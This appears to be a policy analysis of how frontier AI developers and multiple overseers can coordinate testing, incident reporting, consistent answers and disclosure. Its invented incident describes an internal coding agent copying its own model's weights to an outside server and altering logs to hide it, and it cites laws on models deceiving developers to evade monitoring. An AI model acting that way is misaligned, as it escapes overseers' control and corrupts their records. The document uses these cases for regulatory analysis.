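With three independent testers, a safe model has a 14.3% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. Overseers could act only when at least two testers raise an alarm, which would cut that chance to 0.7%. But the group would then miss a real danger 21.6% of the time instead of 2.7%, losing most of the benefit of having three testers.

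A better response to a single alarm is to test more thoroughly. AISI described a pilot system with three tiers. Automated tests first cover many areas in a few days. If they produce a worrying or surprising result, staff spend one or two weeks on manual elicitation and some expert probing. If that is worrying too, they do several weeks of deeper work. This system reduces the work spent on false alarms but doesn't help find dangers that the automated tests miss, and AISI called it an open question how often the lighter tests would miss them.

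False alarms do the most harm when every overseer can stop a release. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, a study of how US agencies share responsibilities, Freeman and Rossi (2012) found the most severe coordination problems where several agencies must all approve something, because each has a veto. If three evaluators could each veto a model's release, their combined false alarm rate would also be the chance of delaying a safe release.

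A second test is easier to justify when the danger is common. Suppose ten of 100 models have a dangerous capability and the first tester misses three of them. A second tester with an unrelated method will catch about two of those three and raise false alarms on about four more of the 90 safe models. If only one of the 100 models is dangerous, the second tester will raise an average of about 22 extra false alarms, instead of two, for each extra dangerous model caught. Overseers might still accept that rate if the danger is a biological weapon and a false alarm leads to two weeks of further testing, but they probably shouldn't for a minor harm. This is a good reason to save repeat tests for models that other evidence suggests are close to a dangerous threshold.

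### When each tester relies on the other

The arithmetic so far assumes that testers work equally hard whether or not someone else is checking. Suppose two testers would each catch a danger 70% of the time if they worked alone, but each relaxes because of the other and catches it only 40% of the time. Together they catch it 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of the time, which is less often than one tester working alone. The pair does worse than a single diligent tester once each one's detection rate drops below about 45%.

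Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, explains why this can happen in government. An engine part works the same way whether or not it has a backup, but people in an agency may respond to overlap by doing less. Their superiors often see only a joint success or failure, so they cannot tell who did less. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes a similar result for legislation that several bodies must review. Each body reads closely only some of the time, so occasionally a bill gets through without a close reading from any of them. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who thinks neglect is the most common result when two agencies receive the same power.

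Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* gives three reasons why more guards at nuclear facilities might produce less security: the guards can fail together, they can leave the work to each other, and the people they protect can take more risks because they feel safe. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's hypotheses. Sagan's third reason could apply to an AI developer that releases a riskier model because three teams have already tested it.

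Overlap can lead to too much checking as well as too little. *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011) presents a mathematical model in which two regulators monitor a firm more in total when they do not fully coordinate.

Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, is the most useful guide to when each outcome is likely. In his model, an overseer, such as a legislature, decides how many agencies to give a task to, and the agencies then choose their policies or how hard to work. Extra agencies can help if their aims differ from the overseer's. They help less if even one agency has similar aims, and several agencies may then do worse than one because each relies on the others. The overseer may not need extra agencies if it can credibly threaten to take the job away.

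Applied loosely to AI, Ting's model suggests that a second evaluator is most valuable when the first has a reason to please the developer. A firm that the developer chose and pays has such a reason, so an overseer should want someone other than the developer to pick the second evaluator. AISI exists to find dangers, so a second government team with the same aims and methods would probably add less. The model is about agencies making policy, though, and evaluators also care about their scientific reputations, which may keep them working hard even when someone else is checking.

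Overseers can reduce the temptation to slack off by having each team write up its findings before it sees anyone else's. They can then see which team found what, and more easily notice a team that keeps missing things.

### Telling duplicates from useful repeats

Freeman and Rossi avoid the word "redundancy" because it suggests that two agencies with the same job do the same thing. In their example, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law, but the department can bring criminal cases, while the commission tends to seek orders about a company's future conduct. They also point out that a second agency can protect against the first one's failures. If the agency responsible for offshore drilling failed to enforce its safety rules, a Coast Guard inspection of the rig might still find the problem.

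AI overseers differ in similar ways, since AISI has specialist knowledge and the AI Office has legal powers. If a register recorded only the subject of their requests, the requests would look like duplicates.

For tests by outsiders, the Frontier Model Forum's report provides a useful set of labels. It divides outside assessments by their function:

- Confirmation checks the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun a test, review its design, or examine whether the results support the developer's conclusions.
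- Robustness work tests the same safety claim with methods that the assessor chooses, including deliberate attempts to break the safeguards.
- Supplementation lends the developer expertise or staff that it lacks, such as biologists who can design a test.

Two reruns of the same test are usually the weakest pair to keep. Both can catch a coding error, but neither will show that the test measures the wrong thing, such as general knowledge of microbiology when the worry is someone's ability to make a weapon. A design review could catch that problem, though it would miss the coding error, so one rerun and one design review make a better pair. Confirmation combined with robustness work is better still. Supplementation should not count as a second test, because the outside experts are helping to produce the developer's first one.

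The forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, and that a model near or past one might also benefit from robustness work. This fits the arithmetic on false alarms. But the forum's members are the companies being tested, and the report lets them decide when to bring in assessors and how thorough the assessments should be. An overseer shouldn't accept a developer's word that its model is far from the threshold when that is the claim in dispute.

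### A rule for each item in the register

The developer and its overseers can drop each item in the register, merge it with similar requests, divide the work by risk area, or repeat it on purpose. Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, borrow a practice from engineering that is a sensible place to begin. Designers go through a system part by part, ask what would happen if each one failed, and add backups where a failure would be worst. This is why a Boeing 747 has three inertial navigation systems. The equivalent question for a register is what would happen if the only answer to an item were wrong.

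| Decision | When to choose it | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | No likely answer would change what the overseer does | A question about a model the developer has withdrawn | The evidence turns out to matter later |
| Merge | Overseers want the same record or the developer's own account | Quarterly summaries for California and Illinois | One mistake reaches every overseer |
| Divide by risk area | Tests need scarce specialists, and a miss would be limited or easy to correct | One team takes cyber attacks and another takes biology | Nobody tests a danger that falls between areas |
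| Repeat on purpose | A miss could be catastrophic, and a second team can use a different method | Cyber tests of a model near a dangerous threshold | False alarms, or teams that rely on each other |

A developer cannot drop a legal duty on its own, but it can ask the overseer to withdraw or narrow a request. The Commission's formal requests must state their purpose, so a provider can point out when an earlier answer already serves that purpose. Governments are unlikely to merge the overseers. Freeman and Rossi think merging US agencies is rarely politically feasible, and most of the AI overseers answer to different governments.

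Merging suits most documents. Five separately written summaries of one risk assessment are not independent checks on each other, because they all rely on the same results. But a wrong number in a merged summary reaches all five overseers. Weaknesses of this sort build up quickly. In an example from Acquisition Talk, a process with 100 steps, each 99% reliable and none with a backup, works only 36.6% of the time. The developer should use some of the hours it saves to have a second person check the summary against the original results.

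The choice between dividing work among teams and having them repeat it matters most for tests. A developer should not make that choice alone, because the developer might, even unintentionally, drop the team most likely to find a problem. Overseers should at least ask which other teams are testing the same capability, what methods they use, and who chose the teams.

Suppose a model did unusually well on automated hacking challenges, and AISI, the AI Office and a contracted evaluator all want to test its cyber skills and see a description of the developer's security. The developer can answer all three security requests with one document, adding whatever detail the AI Office requires. The cyber tests are worth repeating because the model may be near a threshold. But if two of the teams plan to run similar automated challenges, one of them should switch to expert probing or test a risk area that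 nobody else is covering.

### Dividing the work by risk area

Dividing the areas among testers makes good use of scarce experts. AISI said in 2024 that it chose its areas partly to avoid duplicating work elsewhere. But each area then again has only one tester, with a 30% chance of missing a danger. If a model had a dangerous capability in each of five areas, with one tester per area, the chance of missing at least one would be 83%.

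Dividing the work can also leave gaps. Gersen calls a gap between agencies' powers "underlap" and observes that doubt about whether two agencies both have authority is closely related to doubt about whether either does. A scenario in which a model breaks into its developer's servers to copy its own weights could count as cyber offence or loss of control, and each team might leave it to the other. Gaps can also occur within an area. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between kinds of cyber task, so "cyber" is too broad a category to assign. Assignments should list particular skills and name a team for scenarios that cross areas.

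*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal published in August 2026 by the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), combines dividing up examinations with deliberately repeating them. Federal law would divide examinations into five risk areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyber offence, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, which includes loss of control. The government would accredit private verifiers separately for each area, so a developer might need several.

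The proposal has three phases. In the first, government examiners would do all the work, because ARI thinks no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. In the second, the government and one accredited verifier, chosen by the developer, would both examine each area. In the third, two accredited verifiers would examine each area, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. An area would move to a later phase only once the regulator certified that enough accredited verifiers were available. The government would still do a share of the examinations in every area.

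These paired examinations check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Only the government would judge whether the framework is good enough, so ARI does not duplicate that decision. If two examiners' assessments differed markedly, there would be a review, which could lead to another examination. A verifier that acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

The second examiner in ARI's plan addresses several of the problems above. A verifier assigned by the government has less reason to please the developer, and comparing the two assessments could expose careless work. ARI would also pass fees through a fund run by the regulator, cap the share of a verifier's income that comes from any one developer, and rotate examiners. The plan is weaker against shared blind spots. Two firms that learned the same methods to earn accreditation could miss the same danger. Their assessments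 would then agree, so no review would follow. The regulator would need to ask the two firms to use different methods.

Two examiners in each of five areas means ten examinations of each developer, which may be more than the available specialists can manage. Congress has not enacted the plan, but overseers could agree on a smaller version, with one team for each area and a second only where it would help most. If they can staff only six examinations, the sixth should cover the area where the model seems closest to a dangerous threshold. It should go to a team that the developer did not choose and that uses a different method from the first team in that area.

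## Giving consistent answers to different overseers

After a developer and its overseers agree which requests to merge and which tests to repeat, the developer often answers the requests over several months and through different staff. Two overseers that ask the same question can then receive different answers even if everyone is honest. The developer can prevent most of these inconsistencies by drawing every answer from one dated record and telling each overseer exactly what each figure refers to.

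### How honest answers come to differ

Suppose AISI and the AI Office each ask a developer how well its new model can break into computer networks. The developer tells AISI in March that the model completed 38% of a set of hacking tasks, and tells the AI Office in May that it completed 61%. Both figures could be correct if the developer trained the model further in April, switched off its safeguards, or allowed ten attempts per task instead of one. If the developer leaves out the model version and test settings, an official who sees both figures can't tell whether the model improved, the test changed, or someone made a mistake.

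Yes-or-no answers can differ too, because they depend on a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had. If an overseer asked whether such a model had crossed the threshold, one employee could truthfully reply that OpenAI treats it as if it had, and another could truthfully reply that no test has shown that it did.

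California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, while the EU code covers cyber offence in general. A model that greatly helps a human hacker but can't attack anything alone could therefore count as a cyber risk in the developer's EU report but not in its California one.

Incident counts given to different overseers are hard to compare when they were reported on different dates. If a developer reports two incidents to California on 31 March and four to the AI Office on 20 April, two more may have occurred in between, or the developer may have used the broader EU definition for the second count.

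Inconsistencies are more likely when separate teams draft the answers. Lawyers in Dublin might answer the AI Office while a policy team in San Francisco answers the states and researchers talk to AISI. One team may still be copying from a draft that another has corrected, without anyone seeing both answers.

### What counts as a reportable incident

Incident reports are especially prone to these problems because the definitions differ sharply and staff have only days to write. The text of California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

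- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

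The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's law use the same four. The EU code instead lists types of harm, most of them well short of a catastrophe. A developer must report a disruption of critical infrastructure even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused it, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out.

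The table shows how four kinds of event would fare, and what the developer must do afterwards.

| | EU code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, with no injuries | 5 days | No duty to report | No duty to report | No duty to report |
| One user dies after following a model's medical advice | 10 days | No duty to report | No duty to report | No duty to report |
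| A developer loses control of a model, which injures someone | 15 days, if the harm is serious | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| A model deceives its developer during ordinary work, showing a materially increased catastrophic risk | No duty unless a listed harm follows | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
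| What happens if the developer learns more | Updates at least every four weeks, then a final report | Optional amended report | Optional amended report | Optional amended report |

The states' deadlines also start at different moments. California's runs from the discovery of the incident, and Illinois's from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. New York's law mentions both that moment and a formal determination, so it is safest to count from whichever comes first. New York and Illinois also share California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

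The EU's wording leaves more room for doubt. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open. Even summaries of the two-day rule differ. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as covering "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, while Kodama and Chen mention serious disruption but not irreversibility. A developer that relied on the first summary might not report a power cut that ended after an hour. The Commission has published a template to make reports more consistent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

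The whistleblower section of California's law contains a second, broader definition of a critical safety incident, which includes theft of weights that damages property, even if it injures nobody. That definition helps determine which employees have special protection, and it would be a mistake to copy it into the incident procedure.

#### One invented incident under all four regimes

Suppose a developer has released a model in Europe and all three states, and also uses it internally as a coding agent. On Monday 1 March 2027, security staff discover that the agent has copied the model's weights to a rented server outside the company. Nobody has been harmed. The developer has until Saturday 6 March to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office. It does not have to report to the states yet, because they require reports of stolen weights only if a death or injury results.

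At noon on Thursday 4 March, engineers find that the agent altered its logs to hide the copying. The agent was not taking part in a test, and the safety team immediately concludes that the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The incident now meets the states' definition. The developer must report to New York and Illinois by noon on Sunday 7 March, and to California by 19 March. A cautious lawyer would count California's fifteen days from Monday's discovery and file by 16 March.

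The first reports state that the agent copied all the weights. On 10 March, staff establish that the transfer stopped after about a third.

| Report | Main description | Share of weights copied |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, 6 March | Cybersecurity breach | All, until an update due by 3 April |
| New York and Illinois, 7 March | Model deceived its developer | All, unless the developer chooses to amend |
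| California, 16 March | Model deceived its developer | About a third |

An official who compared these reports might think the developer had suffered two incidents, or that it had played one down for California. The required level of detail also differs. The states ask only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists much more for the EU, including who was affected, the chain of events, the root cause and any corrective action. The date could differ too, if one drafter gives the day the agent copied the weights and another gives the day staff found out.

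If the safety team had decided on Thursday that the altered logs did not materially increase catastrophic risk, the three states would have had no right to a report. The developer could avoid much of the confusion by giving the incident one reference number, using it in every report and listing the other overseers it has told.

### Penalties for false or misleading answers

All three state laws forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The laws exempt statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances.

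| Regime | Maximum penalty | Treatment of honest mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can fine a provider for negligent errors as well as deliberate ones |
| California | $1 million per violation | Exempt if made in good faith and reasonable |
| New York | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Exempt if made in good faith and reasonable |
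| Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Exempt if made in good faith and reasonable |

The states ban misleading statements by both large and smaller developers, but their penalties apply only to large ones. False information in an Illinois disclosure statement can cost a further $1,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

A careless error could cost a developer far more in the EU, where the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. AISI cannot fine anyone, but it could lose confidence in a developer whose figures keep changing.

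Older laws can apply to a developer's public statements too. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safeguards and monitoring. It concerns a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents running on experimental OpenAI models. The state brought the case under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. A developer should therefore check its blog posts and testimony, as well as its formal filings, for consistency.

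### Keeping one evidence file

An evidence file is one dated, versioned set of claims and supporting results from which the developer draws all its answers. It works alongside the request register, which records what each overseer asked for. The developer should start the file before anything goes wrong. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains the Commission's reasoning that by the time a provider learns of an incident, the information that pointed to it is often scattered or overwritten.

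The file need not have an entirely new format. *AI Audits*, a memo written in 2025 about the EU code and several draft state laws, proposes one dossier for each model release. The developer would use the EU's Model Report as the template and attach whatever each state requires. Some of those drafts never became law, but the idea would suit the current rules too. An entry for the hacking test might look like this:

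| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model completed 38 of 100 network intrusion tasks |
| Version | Build 7, tested 2 March 2027, safeguards off |
| Test settings | Code editor and terminal, one attempt per task |
| Threshold | Below the developer's second tier for cyber offence |
| Owner | The engineer who ran the test, and a deputy |
| Disagreement | One tester expects more than 50 with ten attempts |
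| Sent to | AISI, 9 March |

The developer can then handle each request in five steps:

1. **Enter the claim first.** Nobody sends an overseer a figure that isn't in the file. If a drafter needs a new one, the people who hold the raw results add it and link to them.
2. **Stamp the version on it.** The model version, test date and settings stay attached to the claim wherever it goes, including into summaries. "The model completed 38% of tasks" is not a complete claim without them.
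3. **Name an owner.** This person confirms that the claim is still true each time someone reuses it. A lawyer may decide whether the developer can share it, but should not be its owner, because the lawyer usually can't tell whether a test result is out of date.
4. **Check the draft against earlier answers.** Someone who didn't write the draft looks up what the developer has already told other overseers on the same point. If the answers differ for a good reason, the new one explains why. If there is no good reason, the developer finds out which answer is wrong before sending anything.
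5. **Correct every copy.** When a figure changes, the owner uses the "sent to" field to find everyone who received the old one. Each gets the old figure, the new figure, and the reason for the change.

In the invented incident, under the fifth step, the developer would have sent the corrected share of weights to New York and Illinois on about 10 March. Both states' laws permit this. Sending it would also have taken little effort and helped protect the developer against an accusation that it knowingly left a false statement uncorrected.

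A developer can use one file and still send different documents to different overseers. A state may need one paragraph while the AI Office needs the full transcripts, and some results are too dangerous to circulate widely. The developer should also restrict access to the file, because anyone who stole it would learn exactly what the model can do.

### OpenAI's attempt at a common document

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a document intended to serve as both its frontier AI framework under California's law and the public summary of the safety and security framework that the EU code requires. OpenAI does not mention the New York or Illinois laws in it, but they are similar enough to California's that much of the text could also be used to comply with them.

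The framework mainly unifies vocabulary. It uses "systemic risk" to mean both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks, and adopts the EU code's four risk categories. For three of these (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control), it defines three tiers of capability. Staff can therefore assess a model once and describe the result to both overseers in the same terms. One report also serves as both the EU's Safety and Security Model Report and California's transparency report.

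For incidents, OpenAI has an AI safety response plan with broad working definitions, and a separate cybersecurity plan that may cover some reportable incidents. Under the safety plan, staff investigate first, then check whether the incident meets each law's criteria. This order is sensible, and in the invented case it would have prompted staff to check the states' rules again on Thursday. But a theft of weights could fall under either plan, so the staff running the two plans would have to share their findings. Neither plan can remove the differences between the laws, and both depend on someone raising the problem. Fried and Sabin reported in September that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues (*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

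Several other things remain separate:

- **Definitions.** OpenAI still has its older Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal computing thresholds. OpenAI (2026) described that document as the foundation of its approach when it announced the new one. Staff who draft from different frameworks could still describe the same model differently.
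- **Responsibility.** OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for the EU code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.
- **Updates.** OpenAI commits to updating its Model Report for models under the EU Act if it has good reason to think that its case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. It also considers an update for its most capable models every six months. California requires a new report only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, so the AI Office could hold a more recent account.
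- **Harmful manipulation.** OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and sets no tiers for it.

The framework also has no procedure for checking answers to different overseers against each other. It provides common terms for an evidence file, but OpenAI would still need the file itself.

Writing for two regimes at once can also increase a developer's legal exposure. A promise written for the EU code might become enforceable in California because it is now part of the developer's framework there. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

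### How an overseer can check for consistency

An overseer can prevent much of the confusion by wording its request carefully. It should ask for the model version, the test date, the state of the safeguards, the tools and the number of attempts along with any test result. For a yes-or-no answer, it should ask what definition or threshold the developer used. It can also ask whether the developer has given another overseer a different answer, and why.

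Comparing answers with other overseers is harder, because the laws on sharing differ. New York's office can choose to send incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk assessments to other government bodies. California's and Illinois's sharing provisions allow officials to send incident reports to the state's legislature and governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies. Neither provision mentions risk assessment summaries or foreign regulators. Where the law is unclear, the simplest solution is to ask the developer for a copy of what it sent elsewhere, or for permission to discuss it.

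When two answers differ, the overseer should compare the version, safeguards, elicitation, definition and date before calling it a contradiction. If the 61% result came from ten attempts per task and the 38% result from one, the difference is in the method, since more attempts should produce a higher score. If the developer reported 61% for one attempt and 38% for ten, on the same tasks and version, one of the figures is probably wrong. Scores can vary somewhat even when the settings match, so the overseer should ask for the raw results before accusing anyone.

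Differences in method are less likely to explain conflicting answers about the facts of an incident. If one report says an agent copied all of a model's weights and another says it copied a third of them in the same transfer, one report is out of date or false, and its date will often show which. An overseer that finds such a conflict should ask for a written correction and check that the other overseers have received it. If the developer repeatedly gives the same overseer the less worrying answer, it may be withholding evidence deliberately.

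### Recording disagreement inside the company

However, a single approved answer can hide disagreement within a developer. Suppose the security team thinks a model is close to a dangerous threshold and the policy team thinks it is well below. If the teams write separately, AISI might hear the first view and California the second. The answers would be inconsistent, but an official who saw both would learn that the company was unsure. If the teams have to agree on one answer, they may settle on vague wording, or on whatever the most senior person believes.

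The developer can record the disagreement in the evidence file. The entry should give the dissenter's role, what they think the right answer is and what evidence would settle the question. If the dissent could change an overseer's decision, the developer should also include it in the answer. "The model completed 38 of 100 tasks, but one of our testers expects more than 50 with ten attempts" is consistent and gives the overseer more information than the score alone.

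This fits the EU code. Kodama and Chen note that signatories must allow staff to openly challenge decisions about risk. OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what might undermine that conclusion, but its framework doesn't mention recording who disagreed.

Written dissent could later help a regulator prove that the company knew about a danger, and some lawyers will object to it for that reason. But a developer that tells overseers about the dissent is much harder to accuse of misleading them. A developer is in the worst position if it records a serious dissent and then sends an answer that leaves it out. From 2028, the Illinois auditor could find the omission.

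Staff may still keep quiet if their managers read the file. California already requires large developers to let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously inside the company, and Illinois will do so from January 2027. A developer could also accept anonymous entries in the disagreement field.

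## Recognising and limiting selective disclosure

A developer can mislead an overseer without writing anything false, by showing only its favourable evidence or by showing the full evidence to only some overseers. An evidence file does not prevent this, because someone still chooses which entries to send. Economists have studied the same problem since the early 1980s, mostly in companies that know more than their investors, and their results help an overseer decide what to infer when a developer does not disclose something.

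### Why silence can be bad news

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains the basic idea with students' grades. Suppose grade averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and each student can show an employer a transcript or withhold it. If only students above 3.8 show theirs, the employer will assume the others average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would then do better by showing a transcript. Once they do, the remaining students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 show theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until practically everyone has disclosed.

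Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version. A seller has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the seller's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom notes that the seller could also be a regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator. Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument that year.

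The rule against misreporting fits AI oversight fairly well, since a developer can face heavy penalties for false statements. If a developer published biological weapons test results for its last four models but not for the fifth, overseers should suspect a bad result, and the developer should expect them to. But the argument also requires the audience to notice that something is missing. Milgrom assumed that the buyer could detect concealment, and left open what happens when the buyer does not know how much data the seller has.

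### When nobody outside knows whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold information even when disclosing it would not harm their firm's business. One explanation, which Smith sets out in full, is that investors can't tell a manager with bad news from a manager with no news. A manager with no news can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent without giving it away.

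The case is simple enough to work through. Suppose a safety test gives a result between 0 (alarming) and 1 (reassuring), with every value equally likely. The developer holds a result with probability *p*, and wants the overseer's estimate of the model's safety to be as high as possible. It will disclose good results and withhold those below some cut-off *t*, which takes five steps to find:

1. The developer may be silent because it has no result. This has probability 1 − *p*, and the overseer's best guess is then the average, 1/2.
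2. It may be silent because its result is below *t*. This has probability *pt*, and such results average *t*/2.
3. The overseer can't tell which has happened, so its estimate after a silence is the average of the two guesses, weighted by their probabilities: [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pt*].
4. A developer whose result is exactly *t* does equally well by disclosing it or staying silent. If it discloses, the overseer's estimate is *t*. The expression in step 3 must therefore equal *t*.
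5. Multiplying both sides by (1 − *p*) + *pt*, doubling and collecting terms gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0.

The solution between 0 and 1 is *t* = √(1 − *p*) ÷ [1 + √(1 − *p*)]. Because every result is equally likely, *t* is also the share of its results that the developer withholds.

| Chance that the developer holds a result | Share of its results it withholds | Chance that a silent developer is hiding one |
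|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 29% |
| 80% | 31% | 55% |
| 95% | 18% | 78% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

If the overseer is 50% sure that a result exists, a developer that says it has none is probably telling the truth, and the overseer can't hold its silence against it. At 95%, silence is much more suspicious, yet the developer still withholds nearly a fifth of its results. The overseer would have to be about 99.99% sure to bring that share down to 1%.

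These figures assume that the overseer draws the right conclusion from silence. If it instead treated every silent developer as average, developers would withhold every result below 0.5, which is half of them. Smith also shows that when results follow a bell curve, the share withheld does not depend on the results' average or spread. So an overseer should not assume that a developer known for safe models withholds less.

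### Why a log of tests is worth more than further questions

An overseer that suspects a gap will usually ask whether the developer has any other relevant results. This is worth asking once, because a false answer can lead to a fine. But a developer can reply that it has nothing further it considers relevant, which is also what a developer with nothing to hide would say. After several more questions, the overseer might be 95% confident that a result exists, up from 80%, but 18% of results in the example would still be hidden.

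A log of every test can make the overseer nearly certain which tests the developer has run. Staff enter each test when they start it, before anyone knows the result, and record the date, the model version and the settings. A missing score then counts against the developer, as in Milgrom's model. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found the same tendency in a later model. The more likely investors were to know whether a firm had received information, the worse the news had to be before the firm withheld it.

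The log has to include abandoned runs and tests that gave odd results, or the developer can hide bad results by calling them failed tests. Someone outside the team should also check it against records of computing jobs. Interviews with staff also help because they let evaluators compare the company's formal account with what employees experienced, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper also warns that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that the evaluators can't see.

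Even a complete log can mislead an official who doesn't have time to read all of it. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of results, and the seller shows the best ones. Suppose a developer has ten independent results, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and an official has time for three. If the developer picks the best three, they will average about 0.82. If the official picks three at random from the log, they will average about 0.5. The official should therefore pick entries at random, and add any test that looks especially important.

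A log also gives a developer a reason not to run tests that it expects to go badly. Dye's calculation uses a fixed probability that the developer holds a result, but a developer can lower that probability by not running the test. Overseers therefore need a list of tests that every developer must run, as well as a log of the tests each developer chose to run.

The theory is probably too pessimistic about disclosure. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they stay silent. AI developers deal with the same overseers repeatedly, and some have published accounts of their own safety incidents. The percentages in the table illustrate how much concealment depends on what the overseer knows, but they do not predict what any particular developer will do.

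### What a second audience changes

A developer talks to investors, customers and rivals as well as to overseers, and these audiences want to hear different things. A very capable model alarms an overseer but attracts investors. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies when a speaker in this position will be honest. Its model covers claims that nobody can check and that the speaker can make freely, such as a developer's statement that it doesn't expect its next model to be dangerous.

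In the invented example below, each number is the developer's gain if an audience believes the truth instead of the opposite. A negative number means the developer would gain by lying.

| Audience | Model is very capable | Model is not very capable |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | −2 | +2 |
| Investors alone | +3 | −1 |
| Both, in public | +1 | +1 |

In private, the developer would tell the overseer that the model was weak and investors that it was strong, whichever was true, so both audiences should ignore what they hear. In public, the two temptations offset each other. The sums are positive in both columns, so the developer does better by telling the truth, and both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It is fragile, however. If the developer gained only 1 from investors who knew the model was strong, the first sum would be −1, and both audiences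 should ignore the public claim too.

A developer's reassuring claim is unlikely to be more credible because two overseers hear it together, since the developer usually wants both to think its model is safe. An official can usefully compare the claim with what the developer tells investors and customers about the same model.

A second audience can also make a speaker less honest, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Suppose a developer is candid with AISI because AISI's experts help it fix problems. If AISI passes everything to the AI Office, which can fine the developer, the developer may stop being candid with either. This depends on whether the developer cares more about the help or the risk of a fine. A laboratory experiment, *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found that adding a second audience changed what people communicated in broadly the way the theory predicts. Departures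 from the predictions tended to disappear as participants gained experience.

Overseers can verify test logs and transcripts, unlike unsupported claims. Koessler (2008), in *Lobbying with two audiences*, found that mutual discipline cannot occur when a speaker can prove its statements, and that the speaker may reveal everything to each of two audiences in private but not to both in public. Overseers might therefore get more verifiable evidence through separate requests than in a joint meeting. Each overseer still needs to know what the others have received, and sharing a list of which results exist would probably reduce the developer's candour less than sharing all the contents.

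Rivals also hear public warnings. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a danger and can warn the public so that others can prepare defences. A competitor that hears the warning infers that the laboratory may be ahead, and may speed up its own research. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often. Paying laboratories to report would bring out more warnings, but each one would also be more likely to provoke a rival. Adding a confidential channel can make each public warning much less likely to do so. The paper is mathematical and does not measure how real companies behave, but it gives overseers a reason to accept warnings in confidence, which the laboratories with the most advanced models may need most.

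### Several overseers directing one developer

So far this section has treated overseers as only receiving information, but they also try to influence what a developer does. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) analyses several "principals" who separately offer rewards to one "agent" whose actions they can't observe. One of its examples is a firm that answers to several levels of government.

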